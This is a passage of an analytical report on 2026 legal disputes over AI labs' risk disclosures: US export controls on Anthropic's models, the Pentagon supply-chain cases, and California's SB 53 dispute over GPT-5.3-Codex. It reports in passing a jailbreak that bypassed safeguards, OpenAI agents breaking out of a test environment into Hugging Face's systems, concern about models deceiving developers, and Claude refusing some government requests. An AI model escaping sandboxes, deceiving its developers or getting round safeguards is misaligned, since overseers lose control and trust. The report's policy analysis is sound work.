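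Anthropic has the better technical case, although it made the comparison with other models itself and chose who saw the report. But the administration's complaint was partly about conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the order would never have happened if the company had paused access or moved to fix the flaw. An official who could not tell a narrow jailbreak from a broad one had also just learned that safeguards advertised on Tuesday had been bypassed by Thursday.

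A second explanation concerns China. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. The letter's formal ground, diversion to foreign military intelligence, fits this explanation better than it fits a flaw in a consumer product. But Commerce may simply have picked the provision that let it act the same day.

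The government also had its own test results. On June 11 Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* explains that this was an authorised exercise on the government's own networks, which Warner cited to argue for faster testing before release. Social media posts later misrepresented it as Anthropic's model hacking the NSA. The exercise helps explain why an official told Axios for *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, a concern that a better classifier for Fable would not have addressed.

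### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington for talks by Sunday, June 14. According to press accounts, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic had said at launch that probably no company could meet that standard. The talks had stalled by Tuesday but later resumed, with co-founder Tom Brown dealing with Lutnick while Amodei kept a low profile, and access returned in stages.

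| 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | On sale to the public | Available to Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Offline for everyone | Offline for everyone |
| June 26 | Still offline | Commerce clears "certain trusted partners" |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce lifts the controls; a set of US organisations has access |
| July 1 | Back for users worldwide | Anthropic announces that access is restored |

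*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) quotes the letter of June 26, in which Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on the risks. The letter of June 30 records Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

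For its side of the bargain, Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but interrupted ordinary coding work more often. It also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the department's own experts thought well of the old safeguards, whose supposed failure had led to the order. Anthropic also promised the government earlier pre-release access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for their tests. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so that labs and governments would have an agreed way to tell minor jailbreaks from emergencies.

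### The power Anthropic had asked for

On June 10, the day after the launch and two days before the letter, Amodei published an essay on AI policy. He compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any model that failed to meet high safety standards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that he used Mythos as his "emblematic example" of the threat to national security. Anthropic published a legislative proposal to the same effect as the essay.

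In his essay, Amodei had asked for qualified third parties to test models for specified risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". In its statement of June 12, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to stop unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts, and said that this order met none of those conditions. The objection is consistent with the essay, because a report from an investor, which the company had to answer within 90 minutes, is far from an independent audit. Still, the essay made it harder for Anthropic to object to the result itself, and the company mostly objected to the procedure and the evidence.

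### Did the warnings cause the order?

The best-known statement of the case against Anthropic came from Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who wrote on the night of the shutdown that a company describing its product as a "munition" in every press release will eventually find a government that believes it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic "wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand". The digital-rights group EFF agreed that the company had fed public anxiety about its models, though it regards the government's treatment of Anthropic as unconstitutional retaliation.

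The Financial Times tried to measure the difference in tone between the two leading labs. In the statements, posts and articles that Anthropic and Amodei published in 2026, about 5 words in every 1,000 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions. For OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, the figure was 0.6, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). Anthropic therefore used such words about eight times as often. The count doesn't measure whether they influenced anyone at the Commerce Department, and it doesn't separate calls for regulation from claims about Anthropic's own models.

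Officials' statements are better evidence. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set", which could refer to Mythos's measured ability as easily as to Anthropic's description of it. Sacks complained that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon and was now putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He was using the company's warnings against it, but he made the complaint the day after the order, to defend the government's decision.

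Several facts count against the theory. The government did not publish the letter, and no press account of its wording mentions Anthropic's warnings, which would have been obvious to cite if they were the legal basis for the order. Other companies raised the alarm with a new finding, which contradicted Anthropic's reassurance that Fable was now safe to sell. Commerce could also have restricted Mythos in April if it had been acting on that month's warning, but it instead approved a list of foreign organisations to receive the model.

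Anthropic had briefed the security agencies privately, and the NSA had seen what Mythos did to classified networks, so the government did not depend on the public warnings for its information. If a lab had published nothing but given the government the same access, officials would still have known nearly everything they knew in June.

When the order was issued, Anthropic was already suing the administration over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, treated the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. But the administration left GPT-5.5 alone, although Anthropic had told it that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Hostility toward Anthropic would explain that just as well as the warnings would.

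The treatment of OpenAI's next model complicates both explanations. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in late June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of customers whom officials had approved. OpenAI had spoken far less about risk than Anthropic and was on much better terms with the White House, but it also faced a restriction because of what its model could do. However, OpenAI received a request rather than an order, and it had not yet put its model on general sale. It also agreed to what the government wanted, having just seen what happened to a competitor that refused. In its declaration about Astra later that summer, OpenAI made a claim about danger at least as strong as Anthropic's, but the release went ahead.

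The warnings probably made the order easier to issue and much easier to defend. They had helped bring Mythos to the attention of cabinet secretaries, so a senior official was already assigned to hear about such problems when Jassy mentioned a jailbreak. But a model with these abilities would have drawn that attention fairly soon whatever its maker said, and the available evidence suggests that the immediate causes were Amazon's report and Anthropic's refusal to withdraw Fable. Although people quoted the warnings constantly that June, nobody has shown that they were necessary for the order to be issued.

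## Anthropic's risk disclosures in the Pentagon supply-chain case

Anthropic's other dispute with the Trump administration was over how the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, partly because it thought Claude was not safe for either. On March 3, 2026, more than three months before the export-control order, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems. Two courts reviewed his decision and reached opposite conclusions.

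### The two restrictions and the two statutes

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations but had always banned the two disputed uses, and the Pentagon had not treated the ban as a security risk. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction before putting Claude on a new military platform, and Anthropic dropped all but two.

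Anthropic based its position on warnings about its own product. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also believed that surveillance with Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Amodei made the argument publicly too, in a long essay in January and a New York Times interview in February.

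Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement two days later, writing that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

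The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and barred any company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The paperwork followed on March 3. Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and each led to a separate case, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its opening brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed the two cases in separate courts on March 9.

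| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 procurement law |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, insert malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, insert malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" information technology |
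| Actions under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation | The § 4713 exclusion |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic on nearly every claim | September 25, 2026, 2–1 for the Pentagon |

### What the Pentagon made of Anthropic's statements

In the file the government submitted to justify its decisions, Amodei's January essay takes up 88 pages, his interview 49, and the Pentagon's own analysis four. Michael wrote the analysis on March 2, three days after Hegseth announced its conclusion.

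Michael warned that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He thought Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company felt its red lines had been crossed. Anthropic accepts something close to the "black box" part. Its own evidence in the case was that models like Claude can produce answers that diverge from their trainers' goals.

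Michael based the "hostile" part on how Anthropic had conducted the dispute. He wrote that during the negotiations the company had gone from a "potentially manageable" problem to an unacceptable threat, citing the terms it insisted on and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". As Judge Lin describes the memo, Michael used Anthropic's public statements mainly to show that the company was untrustworthy. Citing them as evidence that Claude was dangerous would have supported the restrictions he was trying to remove.

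Several of Michael's factual claims failed in court. Anthropic showed, without contradiction, that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, or see what the military asks it. To change the model, Anthropic has to supply a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it. Michael told the court on March 17 that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but his second declaration, filed a week later, omitted the claim. By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and that the danger lay in future versions, which Anthropic might secretly poison.

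Michael had also written that Anthropic demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that this referred to a December meeting where Anthropic had said the military could call and ask for an exception to one of the two bans. His complaint that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during an active operation was based on one remark by an unnamed executive to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

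In public, Michael reportedly also used what Anthropic had published about whether Claude might be conscious and about Claude's constitution, the statement of principles the company trains the model to follow. Neither subject appears in Judge Lin's account of his memo.

A more direct attempt to use Anthropic's warnings against it came from outside the government. On April 23, Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It was the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon, while 15 supported Anthropic. Thayer reportedly quoted a Claude system card, Amodei's estimate of the risk from AI, and test results for Mythos.

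Those quotations would have been awkward for Anthropic, but they had little relevance to the case. Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, so the model's test results cannot have been a reason for the March 3 decision. Amodei's estimate is about AI as a whole, so it is an odd reason to exclude one supplier and keep buying from the others.

### The argument of May 19

The D.C. Circuit had already refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. In its order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

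At the May 19 hearing, two of the three judges worried that AI models are unpredictable, a concern that AI labs often raise themselves. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," Judge Gregory Katsas said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Both suggested that this unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the vendor, might be enough to justify the exclusion. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticized Hegseth's decision.

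Unpredictability is a weak reason to single out Anthropic, because every large model has the problem. It is also a fairly good argument for Anthropic's side of the contract dispute. If nobody can be sure what Claude will do, it makes sense to keep it away from weapons that fire without a human decision.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, including its claim that the government had retaliated against it for speech protected by the First Amendment.

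To prove retaliation in her court, a company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same thing without the speech.

The government argued that contract negotiations aren't protected speech. Judge Lin disagreed, holding that Anthropic's private and public statements about what limits there should be on the government's use of advanced AI addressed a matter of public concern, even though a contract had prompted them. The government did not dispute that its measures against Anthropic would deter people from speaking. If the measures stood, Anthropic expected to lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars overall in 2026. In a brief to the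 court, 38 employees of major AI companies said the measures would discourage professional debate among the people who best understand how AI could be misused.

The evidence of the officials' motive was unusually strong because they had published it themselves. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Michael's memo cited the company's public statements as a reason not to trust Anthropic.

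The government argued in the alternative that it would have designated Anthropic for refusing the contract term even if the company had kept quiet. Judge Lin found that it had not proved this. The restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. By that reasoning, signing would not have prevented the designation. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei "I think we are very close here" about the draft contract.

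According to Judge Lin, the government conceded in the same proceedings that Anthropic's technology is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. That left the government with no technical reason to treat Anthropic differently, only the claim that the Pentagon could not trust the company. She held that § 3252, which concerns adversaries, is aimed at covert acts such as hiding malicious code, and that openly refusing a contract term does not make a supplier a saboteur.

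The procedure was also poor. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who is responsible for research and was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Hegseth told Congress that no less intrusive measure was available, but he didn't discuss any alternatives.

Thayer reportedly cited Mythos, which Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release widely, against the company, but the government's interest in the model helped Anthropic in court. In April the White House held what Anthropic called productive talks about working together on Mythos, and press reports said that the NSA and NASA had begun to use it. Judge Lin wrote that none of this was consistent with a real fear that Anthropic would poison its software.

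Under the judge's ruling, the Pentagon can still stop buying Claude. But she held that it may not expel Anthropic from all federal work or order its contractors to shun the company because of what Anthropic said.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result on the second statute. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote for the majority and gave three grounds for finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. First, Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks. Second, those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Third, the recent disagreement over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when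 needed.

None of these is a claim that the models are dangerous. The majority upheld the exclusion, but not because a system card reported alarming test results or because Amodei fears a catastrophe. The judges had raised unpredictability in May, but the majority kept only a narrower form of that concern, which was doubt about what Anthropic's own restrictions might prevent.

Anthropic's disclosures about its safeguards were more useful to the court. In the background section of the decision, Katsas noted that Anthropic had blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. He quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, on the principles in Claude's constitution, and Amodei on how training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic offers such descriptions to reassure people about the dangers it warns of elsewhere.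 The majority took them as evidence that the company decides what its model will refuse to do.

The two courts also read the same incidents differently. Government users had complained in 2025 when Claude refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency studies dangerous pathogens, so the refusals may well have come from filters Anthropic added because it worried about biological weapons. Judge Lin explained that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and that nobody at the agency appeared to suspect malice. Katsas considered it enough that Claude's restrictions had interfered with government work.

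That difference follows partly from how the majority read the statute. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in the case, explains the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Section 4713 covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On those definitions, the statute can cover a supplier that has no bad motive and openly declares its restrictions. The majority looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". It also gave the Pentagon extra deference because the question concerned national security.

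Anthropic's reasons for the two bans therefore became irrelevant. Even if Anthropic was right that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, the restriction would still have been a supply-chain risk.

The majority rejected the First Amendment claim on the facts. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Judge Lin had asked a somewhat different question, whether the government punished Anthropic for taking the contract dispute to the public. She also reviewed a much wider set of actions, including Trump's ban and the order to contractors, which the government eventually conceded had no statutory basis. The two rulings are still hard to reconcile, because Judge Lin concluded that the refusal alone would not have led to the punishment, while the majority concluded that the refusal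 was the reason for it.

Henderson dissented, concluding from the statute's wording and history that Congress had meant to stop "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". As CCIA quotes her, the majority's definition treats any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon thinks unreasonable as certain to manipulate its own product. Henderson's reading of the statute seems better, because the words "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" come just before "otherwise manipulate", and it would be strange for Congress to end a list of hostile acts with ordinary product design. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

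On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. It argued that the ruling conflicts with Judge Lin's decision and gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where there is no sign of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, since it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under § 4713 despite Judge Lin's ruling on § 3252.

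### How much the disclosures mattered

If Anthropic had refused the two uses but had never published a warning about AI, the D.C. Circuit would probably have reached the same result, because the restrictions, the refusals and the rejected contract term would still have existed. In California, Anthropic could still have won its statutory and procedural claims, but its retaliation claim would have been much weaker without public statements for the government to punish.

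The danger claims therefore helped Anthropic in court more than they hurt it. But according to Judge Lin's findings, Anthropic was in court partly because it had provoked Hegseth by publicly explaining why it would not let the military use Claude in two ways. That explanation was a small part of what the company had said about risk. It had been publishing system cards and warnings for years while the Pentagon was giving it clearances and contracts.

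Anthropic had also acted on its warning that its model was too unreliable for autonomous weapons by restricting that use in its terms. The D.C. Circuit majority objected to the restriction, and Anthropic lost the case because of it. If a lab had given the same warning but sold its model for autonomous weapons anyway, the majority would have had nothing to object to.

### What the retaliation ruling protects

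Judge Lin's decision is somewhat reassuring for AI labs. She treated speech about AI risk as deserving the strongest First Amendment protection, even when the speaker has a commercial interest in the subject and is negotiating with the government. She also refused to let officials justify a security finding by describing their dislike of that speech as a lack of trust. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer would not answer yes or no, but she held that the law already forbids such a cancellation.

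The protection has limits. A district court's ruling does not bind other judges, and the government can appeal. Anthropic also had an exceptional amount of evidence, since the president and a cabinet secretary had announced their motives on social media before the official justification was written. More careful officials would leave a lab with much less evidence. They could also copy what worked in the D.C. Circuit by demanding a contract term the lab is sure to refuse and then excluding it for refusing.

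The biggest gap in protection for system cards is that nothing in Judge Lin's reasoning would stop an agency from restricting a model because its card described a serious danger. The First Amendment restricts punishment for speech but generally allows the speech to be used as evidence. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may use a defendant's words to prove motive or intent. The government's concession that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models helped Anthropic show that officials were reacting to its opinions. A lab that publishes evidence of a danger found only in its own model could not make that argument.

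## Self-declared capability thresholds as legal obligations

California can now fine a lab for failing to follow safeguards it has published, whereas the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for sticking to its own restrictions.

Safety frameworks were voluntary until January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. Before then, a lab that broke its own framework faced criticism, or at worst a lawsuit under some more general law. SB 53 requires the largest developers to write capability thresholds, publish them and comply with them, but sets none itself. If a lab's framework says that a model with a certain ability needs a certain safeguard, the lab has a legal duty to apply that safeguard once it declares that a new model has that ability.

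### What SB 53 requires and forbids

The act applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition only covers harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping control. OpenAI's own definition of severe harm sets a much higher threshold of thousands of victims.

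| What a large developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Review at least once a year |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification | Within 30 days |
| Publish summaries of its risk assessments for a new model, in a system card if it likes | No later than release |
| Send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
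| Report a critical safety incident to the state | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

The term "critical safety incident" covers fewer incidents than the name suggests. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Nobody died when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. An incident like that would count only if it caused catastrophic harm, or if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

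The act also forbids developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The wording does not limit the ban to reassuring statements, so a lab that exaggerated a danger for publicity could in principle break the law too.

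A lab is not liable for a statement that it made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. This exception covers only statements, so it does not excuse a lab that failed to follow its framework, even if the lab sincerely misread it.

Penalties depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation, which legislators cut from $10 million. For the smallest company subject to the full set of duties, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the state attorney general can sue to collect penalties, so victims, rivals and watchdog groups cannot enforce the act. But the act leaves other laws in place, and someone harmed by a model could still cite a lab's violation of its own framework as evidence of negligence. Employees who assess these risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the lab may not retaliate against them.

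New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has much the same structure. The main difference is that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*). The EU's code of practice allows a lab to keep its full framework private and publish only a summary.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

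OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), however, states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

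OpenAI based the rating on three tests. On a set of professional hacking puzzles, the new model did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for its predecessor. It improved most in simulated attacks on whole networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor had completed 8. It was the first model to pass the preset threshold on all three tests, but OpenAI regards passing all three as necessary, not sufficient, for a High rating. The model also solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, an outside security company. OpenAI could have defended either a High rating or a lower one, and it chose High as the more cautious option.

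OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists four measures for a model with that High cybersecurity rating. One requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when the company deploys the model internally on a large scale. These safeguards are meant to protect against the model itself, which might deceive its developers or sabotage their research, rather than against malicious users.

Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it needed the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said that indirect tests had not shown such autonomy in the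 model, that its internal experts agreed, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. It had already put this interpretation in a note in the system card, calling the framework's wording "ambiguous".

The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's column describing the risks, next to the column of required safeguards, which does not mention autonomy. OpenAI explains there that a model with both abilities might get past its sandboxes and monitoring, and so undermine its control of every other risk. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote after reading the documents that "it doesn’t look ambiguous to me".

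OpenAI's interpretation has some basis, since it makes sense for a safeguard to apply only where the risk it addresses is present. A separate entry on long-range autonomy also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is High in another category, which suggests that OpenAI had the combination of the two in mind. But elsewhere the framework lists a model's lack of autonomy as one of the claims OpenAI can make to show that it has protected itself against a misaligned model. Under that scheme, lack of autonomy is a way to meet the requirement, and OpenAI would have to argue it with evidence in a formal report. OpenAI instead used it as a reason the requirement did not apply.

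OpenAI also admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. It had begun monitoring its staff's use of such models, but only after the fact, and conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had seen the model keep making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

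In the same document, OpenAI assumed that the model had dangerous hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked autonomy even though it could not properly measure it. The Midas Project seems to have the better reading of the framework, although no court has considered the question.

If the attorney general did bring a case, OpenAI's defense would depend on the charge. If it were accused of misleading the public about its compliance, it could invoke the good-faith exception and point to its note, which disclosed the problem on the day of release. If it were accused of not following its framework, it would have to persuade the court that its reading of the clause is correct. The act requires courts to construe it liberally to serve its purposes, but gives no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. If courts resolve ambiguities in favor of the labs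 that wrote them, labs will have a reason to write ambiguous frameworks.

### What has happened since

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no public enforcement action seems to have followed. In August a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about a separate matter, the Hugging Face incident, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated testing environment" was secure or isolated. A different OpenAI model caused the incident, so it doesn't settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It does show that the risk described beside the disputed clause, a model getting out of its sandbox, was real within six months.

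OpenAI had promised in February to clarify its intended meaning in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. In May it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under SB 53. On August 18 it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds it had mostly imagined in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the 2025 version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but by August 18 it had known for 11 days that Astra might already have reached that level.

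### How a lab can reduce its exposure

If OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex below High, the disputed clause would not have applied and the Midas Project would have had little to allege. OpenAI described the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, as very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and the clause never came up. So far the cautious rating has brought OpenAI bad press and legal uncertainty, but no fine. Even so, a lawyer at another lab could easily conclude that it is safer to rate a model High only when the evidence is overwhelming.

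Frameworks give labs plenty of room to assign lower ratings. For example, no single test score binds OpenAI's committee. In the May 2026 document, OpenAI adds that a model can pass a test without having reached the threshold the test is meant to detect. This is sound, because the tests are only proxies for what a model could do in the world. But this discretion would make it hard for an attorney general to prove that a low rating was unreasonable.

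Giving a low rating is risky because the rating is itself a statement about catastrophic risk. If a lab's staff believed a model was High and the lab published a lower rating, the good-faith exception would not protect it. An investigator would need internal documents or a whistleblower to show what the staff believed.

A lab can also raise the threshold or stop tracking the risk. OpenAI used to say it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it revised its framework to allow the release of models rated "high" if they had adequate safeguards, Fortune (2025) reported. It removed the "low" and "medium" levels, saying they played no part in its day-to-day decisions. It also stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that models could manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems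 needed solutions across society. It planned to address persuasion through its usage rules and monitoring for misuse.

The May 2026 document also changes a threshold. Its middle tier for cyberattacks repeats most of the definition of High, but adds that the model must provide "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". A lab could use this added requirement to argue that a model does not meet the threshold. OpenAI did not give a specific reason for adding it.

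Vaguer wording has a similar effect. For a Critical model, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The new document defines its top cyber tier in almost the same words as Critical, but its section on safety measures does not require a halt. In that section, OpenAI promises to apply "appropriate" measures and not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

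OpenAI says it has two documents because the new one explains how it meets its legal duties, while the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them. This is plausible, since California and the EU define the relevant harms differently from OpenAI. But OpenAI's firmest promises remain in the Preparedness Framework, which it does not designate as its legal framework.

SB 53 may still cover those promises. It defines a framework as a developer's "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk, whatever the developer calls them, and OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices. The ban on misleading statements also covers both documents.

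Finally, a lab can give itself the right to change its promises. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI said it might lower its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It argued that such a release would raise the danger to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own precautions could achieve. To lower them, OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause, also because of less careful competitors.

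None of this proves that the labs were avoiding SB 53. OpenAI made its 2025 changes five months before the governor signed the act, and competition explains Anthropic's rewrite at least as well as California law does. Only the May 2026 document is explicitly a response to legal requirements.

### The legal advice to promise less

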